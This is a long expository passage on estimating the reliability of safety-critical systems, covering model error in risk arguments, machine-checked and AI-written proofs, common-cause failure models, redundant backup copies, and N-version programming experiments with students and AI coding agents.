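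Poor records cause a similar problem. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied logs that record a failure but not its type, such as whether a car's safety monitor missed a danger or raised a false alarm. They found that attempts to use these logs cautiously could still lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

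### Errors in the calculation

When testing can't reach a target, engineers calculate the failure rate instead, and the calculation may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report on a risk really gives the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

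If the report calculates a risk of one in a billion, the first term is about 10⁻⁹. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is, the second term is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. The total is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Refining the original calculation until it gave 10⁻¹² would barely change that total.

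A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. They also examine a safety study that put the risk of a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York creating a planet-destroying form of matter below two in a billion per year. The study's argument had about thirty steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far more than the calculated risk.

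The study did contain a gap. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies have survived bombardment by cosmic rays, but nobody would be around to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not hidden a real danger.

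This illustrates the weakest part of the method, estimating the chance of disaster if the argument fails. A bad argument for safety is not evidence of danger, and for exotic physics nobody knows what number to use. Ord and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, but their main point still holds because almost any plausible number is larger than the tiny figures in such reports. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who had worked on the safety of CERN's collider spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Such a figure gives no more assurance of safety than one in a billion unless the argument behind it is extraordinarily reliable.

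In engineering, past mistakes give a better idea of what happens when a safety claim is wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt on Arguments for High Dependability* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) applies the same calculation to a newly approved system. If assessors are 99% sure that the system fails at most once in a billion demands, and certain that it fails at most once in a thousand, the lowest failure rate they can claim is about one in 100,000. Safe operation improves this figure slowly. If they are instead 80% confident in a rate of one in 100,000, they need a thousand accident-free demands before they can claim one in 10,000.

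Adding a second, separate argument for safety helps more than strengthening the first. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90% of new airliner models have an accident risk of one in ten million per flight, while the other 10% have a risk of one in a hundred. A passenger on a new model would face a risk of about one in a thousand. If engineers could show by separate reasoning that even the bad models have a risk no higher than one in 10,000, the passenger's risk would drop to about one in 100,000.

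If a safeguard's design never changes, a possible flaw in it adds less risk over long periods than a constant failure rate with the same first-year risk. Suppose the design has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed design fails at a rate of one in a thousand per year. The risk in the first year is one in a million. If that rate stayed constant, the risk over 10,000 years would be 1%. But the design is either flawed or not, and if it isn't, the flaw can never cause a failure. The risk is about 0.1% over 10,000 years, and it gets no worse over a million. A civilisation that replaced the safeguard with a new design every fifty years would go through 20,000 designs in a million years. On average, twenty of them would be flawed, and the chance that at least one failed while in use would be about 62%.

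### Machine-checked proof

A mathematical proof can give grounds for believing that a program has no faults of a particular kind. Programmers write a specification, an exact mathematical statement of what the program should do, and then prove that the program always does it. A proof checker, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), confirms that every step of the proof follows from a small set of logical rules.

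A mathematical proof covers every possible input to a program. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 10²⁵ years, but a proof can cover them in a few pages.

A proof of this kind applies to a mathematical description of the program, and it holds for a real machine only if several other conditions are met. The specification has to capture what people need. The compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the processor, has to preserve its meaning. The processor and memory have to behave as described, which they will not do if a chip wears out or radiation flips a bit. Any unproved software the program relies on has to work correctly, and the proof checker must not accept false proofs.

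A proof of correctness can rest on a false assumption, as happened with binary search, a standard way to find an item in a sorted list. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Jon Bentley published a version with a proof that no machine had checked. The program found the middle of the list by adding two positions and halving the sum. The proof did not account for the fact that the sum can exceed the largest number a computer can store. The same mistake stayed in Java's standard library for nine years because it mattered only for lists of about a billion items.

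In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini knew of no practical problem simple and well understood enough for proof to give nearly complete assurance. They expected better tools to reduce errors in proofs, but thought the gap between description and reality would remain. Programmers have since proved some substantial systems correct, and the record of those systems supports both expectations.

One of these systems is CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C, whose developers proved that the machine code it produces behaves as the original program should. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes tests of CompCert and other compilers using millions of randomly generated programs. The researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every other compiler sometimes produced wrong code. The errors they found in early versions of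 CompCert were outside what the proof covered, for instance in the part that first read the C program. After CompCert's developers fixed these errors, about six processor-years of testing found no more cases of it producing wrong code.

By the 3/t rule, six years of testing without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about one in 17,500 hours. The comparison with other compilers is stronger evidence. The same tests found mistakes in the optimising stages of every other compiler tested, but none in CompCert's, which its developers had proved correct.

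In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three systems that keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or give users wrong results. Eleven were in unproved code that connected the proved part to the operating system and network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found no errors in the proved protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. All three systems had serious faults, so proving a system's core correct does not justify treating the whole system as faultless.

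### Proofs written by AI

Mathematical proof used to be too expensive for most software. The seL4 operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's memory and processor time, has about 8,700 lines of C. Klein and colleagues (2009) report in *seL4* that proving it correct took about 20 person-years.

AI has since made large proofs much faster to produce. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that dozens of AI agents working under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes how the company's agents took 24 days to produce a checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long. The work exposed errors, most of them minor, in published arguments that mathematicians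 had relied on for decades. This fits the warning by Ord and colleagues that even careful reasoning often contains mistakes.

Software is harder than mathematics in one respect, which is stating what must be proved. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, but a full specification of an operating system or a power-plant controller can be long and disputed. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) gave AI models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for automatic proof, but only 27% in Lean. Most of the programs were small, and the models of 2026 are far more capable than those tested.

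A larger example came in early 2026, when Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described how the AI model Claude had rewritten zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean with little human guidance. Claude also proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. The programmer Kiran Gopinathan then ran the new library on more than 100 million test inputs. The tests revealed no memory errors in the proved code. They did reveal one in the software that runs Lean programs, as well as a way to crash an unproved part of the library. Both faults were outside the proofs, as in the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied.

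When proofs take less work to produce, engineers can verify more of this surrounding software, including compilers and operating systems, but this helps less with getting the specification right. Even if AI writes the program, the proof and the specification, somebody still has to decide whether the specification describes what people want, because a proof checker can't determine that.

### Pairing an ordinary channel with a "possibly perfect" one

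A proof can fail to cover something, so engineers may prefer to combine a proved safeguard with another one. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel is "Possibly Perfect"* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) analyses a system with two channels, either of which can shut down a plant in an emergency. Channel A is complex, and engineers have tested it enough to estimate its probability of failure on demand, p. Channel B is simple enough that it may have no faults, and q is the probability that it has at least one.

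Multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities would be unsafe, because an emergency that defeats one may also be hard for the other. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this by multiplying p by q. If B is perfect, the system cannot fail. If B is imperfect, they assume the worst, that it fails whenever A does. For known values of p and q, whether B contains a fault doesn't affect A's chance of failing in a randomly chosen emergency, so

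probability that both channels fail ≤ p × q

If p is one in 10,000 and q is one in 100, the system fails at most once in a million demands. Showing this by testing the pair would take three million demands without a failure, while testing A alone to establish p takes 30,000.

The advantage of a possibly perfect channel grows over time. If the system had an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing on each demand, it would have a 63% chance of failing at some point in a million demands. With a possibly perfect channel, that chance can never exceed q, which is 1%, because the system never fails if B is perfect. This limit applies only to design faults, and only while the equipment running B keeps working as its designers assumed.

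In practice nobody knows p and q exactly, and one mistake could make both estimates wrong, for example if the two channels follow the same faulty account of what counts as an emergency. Littlewood and Rushby suggest setting aside a probability for such a shared mistake and assuming that the system then fails. If that probability is one in a thousand, the total risk is slightly over one in a thousand, however good the two channels are. Adding a proof to B does not remove this risk, which is another case of the model-error problem.

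A figure like one in a hundred for q is also hard to justify. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an assessor with no other information would need to see 98 earlier channels, built and proved in the same way, all turn out faultless. Fonseca and colleagues found bugs in all three systems they examined.

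## Models of redundancy and shared causes of failure

Multiplying failure probabilities gave the three emergency pumps in the earlier example a one-in-a-billion chance of failing together. Three safeguards against the same disaster, any one of which can prevent it, do equally well if each fails in a given year with a probability of one in a thousand and the failures are independent:

10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹

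A fourth safeguard would lower the annual probability of failure to 10⁻¹². A 99% chance of lasting a billion years requires only 10⁻¹¹ per year, so four fairly ordinary devices, each repaired whenever it failed, could apparently protect a civilisation for that long.

Engineers and statisticians have built several models of dependent failures, and in most of them a small degree of dependence removes nearly all the benefit of the third and fourth safeguards.

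### The beta factor

The simplest of these is the beta-factor model, which goes back to Fleming (1974), in *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems*. It divides each component's failures into two groups. A fraction β (beta) have causes that disable all its redundant partners at the same time, and the rest strike that component alone. If each component has a total failure probability Q, the chance that all n of them fail is approximately

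βQ + [(1 − β)Q]ⁿ

If three safeguards each fail with probability 10⁻³, and 1% of each one's failures come from a cause that disables all three, the probability of a shared failure is 0.01 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵. The probability that all three fail independently is slightly under 10⁻⁹. The joint probability is therefore about 10⁻⁵, ten thousand times higher than the 10⁻⁹ obtained by multiplying the three failure probabilities.

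| Number of safeguards | All failures independent | 1% shared | 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 10⁻³⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

If 1% of each safeguard's failures have a shared cause, adding a second safeguard makes the system about ninety times safer. The third cuts the remaining risk by only 9%, and the next seven together cut it by about 0.01%. From then on, halving β, the shared fraction, halves the risk, while adding more safeguards of the same kind barely reduces it. Over 10,000 years, a joint failure probability of 10⁻⁵ per year gives a 9.5% chance of total failure, compared with 0.001% if the safeguards were independent.

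β would have to be about one in a million for the shared failures of three such safeguards to matter no more than the independent ones. Nobody could confirm that from records. By the same reasoning as the 3/t rule for tests, engineers would need to see about three million failures, none of them shared, to be 95% confident that β was that low. At one failure per safeguard per thousand years, that would take three billion safeguard-years.

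A single nuclear plant has too few multiple failures to estimate β, the fraction of failures that have a shared cause. *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, a 1989 manual by Pickard, Lowe, and Garrick for the American nuclear industry and its regulator, describes a common method in which analysts may take the total failure rate from the plant's own records and β from a wider collection. Software is even harder to assess, and Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* that there is no agreed method for modelling the software reliability of digital systems in nuclear plants.

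In the 1989 manual, these models cover only the shared causes that the analyst has not represented separately. If three pumps depend on one power supply, the analyst models the supply as a component with its own failure probability. The beta factor covers the remaining shared causes, such as a damp room or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on every pump.

Engineers can rule out some of these causes by looking closely at the plant. In one of the manual's examples, workers service three pumps a month apart and test each pump a month after its service. The first test will probably reveal a mistake on the first pump before anyone repeats it on the third. But as engineers find and deal with shared causes, β increasingly stands for causes nobody has thought of, so a very low β is hard to defend even for a carefully designed system.

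### Partial failures

The beta-factor model assumes that every shared cause of failure disables the whole group of components. In *Représentation des défaillances de cause commune d'un système programmé de grande taille*, a study of reactor control systems, Deleuze, Brinzei and Villaume (2014) consider this assumption reasonable for a handful of components but very pessimistic for several dozen. Real shared causes often disable only two or three components.

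One remedy is to add parameters. In the multiple Greek letter model, β is the fraction of a component's failures that also affect at least one other redundant component, γ (gamma) is the fraction of those shared failures that affect at least two others, and so on. If β is 1% and γ is 50%, the chance that all three safeguards fail is about 5 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁵.

The alpha-factor model uses the fraction of failure events that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) explains that the model's main practical advantage is that it separates a component's total failure rate, which engineers usually know well, from how often failures are shared, which they usually know very little about. In *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026) examine a newer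 version of the model that also accounts for what caused each failure.

The binomial failure rate model, the subject of *Estimators for the Binomial Failure Rate Common Cause Model*, comes closer to describing a mechanism. In the model, shocks such as overheating occasionally hit the whole group of components, and each component has some chance of failing in each shock. Later versions add lethal shocks, which cause every component to fail.

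Deleuze and colleagues list default values for this model, which can be applied to the three safeguards with Q still at one in a thousand. The yearly chance of an ordinary shock is about one in 2,500, and each safeguard has a 20% chance of failing in it. The chance of a lethal shock is one in 200,000. The probability that all safeguards fail is about 8 × 10⁻⁶ with three safeguards and about 5 × 10⁻⁶ with ten. Nearly all of the probability with ten safeguards comes from lethal shocks, and adding more safeguards cannot reduce that part.

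The more detailed models therefore better describe how quickly the risk falls as components are added, but they don't remove the lower limit. If any single cause can destroy the whole group, the joint risk is at least as high as the probability of that cause. Engineers also need data to estimate the extra parameters. Deleuze and colleagues say the binomial model's main weakness is that its parameters are hard to match to anything engineers have observed.

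### Why separately written programs fail together

A beta factor accounts for components failing together but doesn't explain why they do. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why separately written programs can fail together even when the programmers have no contact with one another. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others, so the programs are more likely to fail on the same ones.

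Different teams could write many different programs to the same specification. For each possible input x, let θ(x) (theta) be the proportion of those programs that get it wrong, which measures how difficult the input is. If two teams work in isolation, their programs can be treated as two random draws from this population, so they fail independently on any given input, and the chance that both fail is θ(x)².

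But nobody knows in advance which input will arrive, so the chance of a joint failure is the average of θ² over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. By the definition of variance,

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the result of the multiplication rule. The variance measures how much inputs differ in difficulty. It is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise. When it is positive, even programs written in complete isolation fail together more often than the rule predicts, because if one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

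Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) give an invented example in *Modelling software design diversity*. A program can face five kinds of demand. The first makes up 99% of cases, and every program handles it. Each of the four rare kinds causes between 10% and 70% of the programs that teams might write to fail. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of demands. If two programs failed independently, both would fail together on 0.0034% of demands, but the true figure is 0.37%, so adding the second program cuts the failure rate by only about a third.

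More versions still help in this example. If one working program is enough, ten versions all fail together on about 0.015% of demands, 38 times less often than a single program fails. If their failures were independent, the probability would be 4 × 10⁻²³. Each further version eventually multiplies the risk by about 0.7, the probability that a program fails on the hardest demand. Unlike in the beta-factor model, the risk can keep falling towards zero, provided that no input makes every program that anyone would write fail. A mistake in the specification creates such an input, because every team that follows the specification will get it wrong.

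Systems that vote do worse. Eckhardt and Lee studied majority voting among programs that each fail on an average of two inputs in 10,000, where a tenth of programmers get the hardest inputs wrong. Five versions would be enough to bring the failure probability below one in a billion if the programs failed independently, but it takes seventeen with the spread of difficulty they assumed.

If more than half of programmers would mishandle some inputs, then as versions are added the risk of failure levels off at the probability of meeting such an input, because the majority is usually wrong on it. In another example, seven versions are better than any larger number, because on such inputs extra versions make a wrong majority more likely. The examples use illustrative distributions of difficulty, chosen without data on the real spread, so the particular numbers prove little.

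The model also describes averages, so two particular programs might fail on entirely different inputs, while another two might contain the same fault. Estimating the variance for a new project would require commissioning a large number of programs for it, which only experimenters do. The model therefore shows engineers why they shouldn't multiply the programs' failure probabilities, but it doesn't give them a number to use instead. It also assumes that the teams are isolated, whereas real programmers learn from the same textbooks and ask the same people to clarify the specification.

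Littlewood and colleagues point out that other researchers have extended the argument to systems without software. The "input" can be a temperature, a vibration or an unusual kind of accident, and if some conditions are harder than others on every component, the components will tend to fail together. Components with very low average failure rates can still be strongly dependent if their few failures all occur under the same rare conditions.

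### Deliberate diversity

Eckhardt and Lee's teams differ only by chance. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that use different methods on purpose, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A for method A and θ_B for method B, and the chance that one program of each kind will fail on the same input is

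average of θ_A × average of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. If it is negative, the pair is less likely to fail together than if their failures were independent.

Suppose half of all emergencies are floods and half are fires. Programs written by method A fail in 1.9% of floods and 0.1% of fires, and these rates are reversed for programs written by method B. Every program fails in 1% of emergencies on average, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together once in 10,000 emergencies. Two programs written by method A fail together almost twice as often. A method A program and a method B program fail together about once in 53,000 emergencies, which is about a fifth of the rate for independent failures.

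This is the strongest theoretical argument for diversity, but nobody can yet rely on it for a real system. Littlewood and colleagues note that showing the covariance is negative would take many programs written by each method, and they think the covariance will usually be positive. Mixing methods is still better on average than repeating one, if the methods are equally good in other respects. If method B is much less reliable than method A, an A and a B can be worse than two As, however different their weaknesses are.

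Diversity can even make a system that takes a majority vote less reliable. Suppose there are three rare kinds of emergency. Programs written by method A fail in the first and second, those written by B in the second and third, and those written by C in the third and first. In each kind of emergency, two of the three methods fail, so a vote among A, B and C gives the wrong answer. Three programs written by method A would handle the third kind correctly.

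Engineers often go further and give each channel a different job, for example by having one shut down a reactor when the temperature is too high and another when the pressure is too high. Littlewood and colleagues accept that this makes one physical cause less likely to disable both sets of sensors, but argue that it doesn't justify assuming that design mistakes are independent, because the same unusual accident may be hard to foresee in both designs. Experimenters have tested how independently separately written programs fail, most recently with programs written by AI models. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) found in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* that the failures of these AI-written programs are still correlated.

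### Copies that could last forever

In *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) asked whether keeping redundant copies of something, such as a body of information, could give it a real chance of surviving forever even though each copy will eventually be lost.

In their model, each copy has a fixed probability µ (mu) of perishing in each period, independently of the others. As long as one copy survives, it can quickly replace those that perished. With N copies, the chance of losing all of them in one period is µᴺ. If N stays fixed, this is a constant risk, and eventual loss is certain. The number of copies therefore has to grow, so that the joint risk keeps falling. If N(t) is the number of copies in period t, the chance of surviving forever is the product of the chances of surviving each period:

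P = (1 − µᴺ⁽¹⁾) × (1 − µᴺ⁽²⁾) × (1 − µᴺ⁽³⁾) × …

If no single factor is zero, this product is above zero exactly when the risks µᴺ⁽ᵗ⁾ have a finite sum. One extra copy per period would easily achieve that, because the risks would then be µ, µ², µ³ and so on. Sandberg and Armstrong proved that much slower growth is enough. The number of copies can grow as the logarithm of time, N(t) = logₐ t, if the base a satisfies

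1 < a < 1/µ

The proof turns the joint risk into a power of t. Since µ raised to the power logₐ t equals t raised to the power logₐ µ, the risk in period t is

t⁻ˢ, where s = ln(1/µ) / ln a

The sum of t⁻ˢ over all periods is finite exactly when the area under the curve t⁻ˢ from 1 to infinity is finite. That area is 1/(s − 1) when s is greater than 1 and infinite otherwise. The exponent s is greater than 1 exactly when a is less than 1/µ. A smaller base makes the number of copies grow faster, so this condition sets a minimum growth rate. If a is 1/µ or more, the sum is infinite and loss is certain. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a real scheme has to start with a few copies and add the logarithm to them. Neither this nor rounding to whole copies affects whether the sum is finite.

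Suppose each copy has a 10% chance of perishing per century, so a must be less than 10, and the scheme starts with two copies. If it adds one copy for every tenfold increase in elapsed time, a is exactly 10. The joint risk in each century is then 1% divided by the century's number, which falls so slowly that loss is eventually certain. If it adds two copies for every tenfold increase, the joint risk is 1% divided by the square of the century's number. This is the same series as earlier, so the total risk over all time is about 1.6%, and the chance of surviving forever is 98%. After a billion years, this scheme would need only sixteen copies.

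Keeping up the numbers takes little work, although the paper's formula for the copying rate suggests otherwise. The formula multiplies the number of copies by µ to find how many remain after each period, but µ is the fraction that perish. On average, (1 − µ)N(t) copies survive, and there have to be N(t + 1) at the start of the next period. Each survivor must therefore become

R = N(t + 1) / [(1 − µ)N(t)]

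copies, counting itself. Because a logarithm grows ever more slowly, N(t + 1)/N(t) approaches 1 and R approaches 1/(1 − µ). The paper has R approaching 1/µ. At a risk of 10% per century, the corrected figure is 1.11 and the paper's is 10. With sixteen copies, this means making about 1.6 new ones per century to replace losses, plus a rare addition. The mistake overstates the effort and has no effect on the theorem.

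Sandberg and Armstrong also considered copies that become safer over time, and their result again seems too demanding. If each copy's risk falls in proportion to 1/√t, the joint risk of three copies falls as t⁻¹·⁵, which has a finite sum, so three copies are enough forever. Their method makes the number of copies keep growing because its rescaling of time also makes repairs less and less frequent.

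### Correlated copies

The theorem still holds under some kinds of correlation. In one of the paper's examples, a fraction r of the copies always fail or survive together and the rest are independent. The linked copies then count as a single copy, so M copies give the same protection as 1 + (1 − r)M independent ones. If half are linked, the scheme above needs 30 copies after a billion years instead of 16, and if 90% are linked, it needs 150. The number still grows only logarithmically with time. Even if correlation squared the number needed after a billion years, 256 copies would be enough.

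All these cases assume that adding enough copies can make the shared risk arbitrarily small. This assumption fails if some cause has a fixed probability c per period of destroying every copy, however many there are. The chance of surviving T periods is then at most (1 − c)ᵀ, which approaches zero as T grows.

With a beta factor of 1%, 1% of the 10% risk per century is shared, so c is 0.1% per century. Four copies would then last about 91,000 years on average, while sixteen copies, or even a million, would last about 100,000 years. For a 99% chance of lasting a billion years, c can be at most one in a billion per century, which means that at most one in 100 million of the losses can be shared. Adding copies does not lower c, so the shared risk has to be reduced in some other way.

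Adding copies can also raise the risk. Sandberg and Armstrong mention that a large collection might attract terrorists. Their model counts only the complete loss of a copy, but a damaged copy that is mistaken for a good one can pass its errors to replacements made from it. Error-correcting codes address this problem.

Some shared risks come from the scheme itself. The system that checks for missing copies may overlook one, or the system that replaces them may fail. Sandberg and Armstrong suggest having several independent management systems and a further layer to replace those that break, which would form a tree that slowly grows taller. This helps against random breakdowns, but it assumes that the management systems, like the copies, fail independently. Another layer doesn't help if all the management systems run the same faulty program.

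Physical resources are a more distant limit. Because nothing travels faster than light, the number of copies can grow at most as the cube of time, which is far faster than the scheme needs. The expansion of the universe will eventually put new material out of reach, and matter may not be stable enough to store information forever.

Sandberg and Armstrong concede that risks affecting all copies alike will probably dominate in practice. They see no advantage in making more copies once the chance of losing all of them to separate, coincidental failures is negligible.

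## Experiments on whether separate versions fail separately

Researchers can use software to test directly whether redundant components fail separately. They have many people write the same program, run every version on the same inputs and count how often several fail together. Most of these experiments study majority voting among separately written programs, known as N-version programming.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

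Knight and Leveson reported the best-known experiment in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a hypothetical missile defence system. The program takes up to 100 radar echoes, checks fifteen conditions (such as whether a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given size), and determines whether to launch an interceptor.

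Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with one another. They also rewrote the specification to remove ambiguities that an earlier experiment had exposed. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from the corresponding output of a trusted reference program. Each input represented an unusual radar event, and they estimated that a real system would take about twenty years to encounter a million of them.

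Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on only 0.07% of inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). They did so on 1,255. Three or more should have failed together less than once in the whole experiment, but this happened 704 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program also failed on all of them.

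About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, when writing the check for whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as 0. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed every time the second did. The students also gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest, as Eckhardt and Lee's account of difficult inputs would predict.

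### The dispute over the method

The computer scientist Algirdas Avižienis, who had developed N-version programming at UCLA, rejected the result, arguing in *Software Fault Tolerance* (Avizienis 1990) that Knight and Leveson had not really tested his method. His rules require a coordinating team to answer all questions in writing and keep records, so that investigators can later trace how a mistake spread from one team to another. The specification can also require teams to use different languages, algorithms and tools. Without these precautions, he wrote, the numbers measured only "their casual programming process and their classroom programmers". He and his colleagues pointed to their own experiment, in which six teams wrote an aircraft landing program in six languages. Among the 82 faults that the teams removed before the programs were accepted, there was only one identical pair.

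Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, replied that they too had separated their programmers and answered their questions in writing, and that the two universities were 3,000 miles apart. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience had made mistakes that coincided with a beginner's. They also objected that the UCLA group had counted faults without measuring how often the programs failed together. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and many of the joint failures in their own experiment had come from faults that looked unrelated. They added that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ.

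Mark Joseph, another critic, argued that a vote gives a wrong answer only if most of the programs make the same mistake. If they are wrong in different ways, the system can detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer when one is needed has still failed. Which of them is right depends on whether the system can stop safely. A Swedish railway system with two programs turned its signals red whenever they disagreed, so detecting a disagreement was enough. A safeguard that has to act to prevent a disaster can't safely stop when its programs disagree.

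Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument about independence. A later NASA experiment with 20 programs, in which their critic John Kelly took part, used a development method close to UCLA's and also rejected independence. But Avizienis was right that the benefit of redundancy depends on how the versions are made, and an experiment on one small program written by students can't show how large that benefit would be elsewhere. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for the problem they had studied.

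### The same experiment with AI agents

Few organisations could afford to write dozens of versions of a program, but AI has made this cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents, which let an AI model write, run and correct code by itself. They kept the original specification, the 200 entry tests and the million random inputs. They used 23 models across five agent systems and had each model write the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 12 did not produce the required program, 5 produced programs that crashed and 4 produced programs that gave wrong answers, leaving 48 versions.

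More than half of these programs, 27, never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. This comparison understates the dependence, because one very bad program failed 10,469 times and would often have failed alongside others by chance. Without that program, there would still have been at least 419 joint failures, compared with about 30 expected under independence.

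Nearly all the joint failures came from one kind of mistake. The published comparison of pairs of programs implies that sixteen programs (four in Pascal, four in Python and eight in Rust) failed on exactly the same 419 inputs. The programs had to decide whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of them calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle can contain them. Changing the programming language or the agent system did not prevent the mistake.

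The circle problem was hard but clearly specified. A smaller group of failures came from an ambiguity in the specification, which did not say which of two methods to use when measuring an angle. The methods give the same result in exact arithmetic, but the programs had to treat nearly equal numbers as equal, and this made the methods give different answers in borderline cases. In those cases, what counts as a failure depends on which method the reference program uses.

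### What voting gained

Ron and colleagues then tested every group of three programs, counting a group as failed when at least two of its programs failed. The table compares their results with the 1986 results. The students' voting figures, and both voting figures that assume independence, are calculated from the published failure counts.

| Results on a million inputs | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
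|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Joint failures expected if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures per group of three, if independent | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Average failures per group of three, observed | 37 | 131 |

Voting in groups of three cut the AI programs' average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 groups never failed. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have been about 0.3, more than 400 times lower. The students' programs were individually less reliable, but groups of them failed less often than groups of AI programs because the students' mistakes were more varied.

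Much of the AI programs' gain came from outvoting the one very bad program. Just discarding that program would have cut the average to 173. Voting could not help against the circle mistake that sixteen programs shared. A quarter of all groups contained at least two of those sixteen, and each of these groups still failed 419 times.

The number of groups without failures is also weaker evidence for voting than it seems, because in 10,296 of them at least two members had never failed on their own, so the majority could not have been wrong. Of the 7,000 groups with two or more flawed members, only 1,548 never failed. Voting is still useful to someone who cannot tell which programs are bad, since the worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 times for the worst single program.

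These results fall far short of supporting the aviation target of one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/t rule, a million inputs without a failure show with 95% confidence only that a group fails on fewer than three inputs in a million. If one unusual radar event occurs every ten minutes, as Knight and Leveson assumed, that limit is about one failure in 55,000 hours. The aviation target is about 18,000 times stricter. The thousands of groups without failures do not strengthen the evidence, because they all combine the same 48 programs and ran on the same million inputs.

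### Mistakes that AI models share

Results from one specification may not hold for other problems. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve AI models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. About 66% of the pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, 72% of pairs did.

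They measured reliability as the share of problems on which a program, or a group's majority vote, passed every test. It rose from 88% for single programs to 90% for groups of three and 91% for groups of five. This was less than half the improvement that independent failures would have given, and groups whose programs all came from one model achieved about a quarter of that expected improvement. Using different models helped most, while changing the instructions given to a model made little difference. The best combination of two models reached 97%, but the strongest model alone reached 98%.

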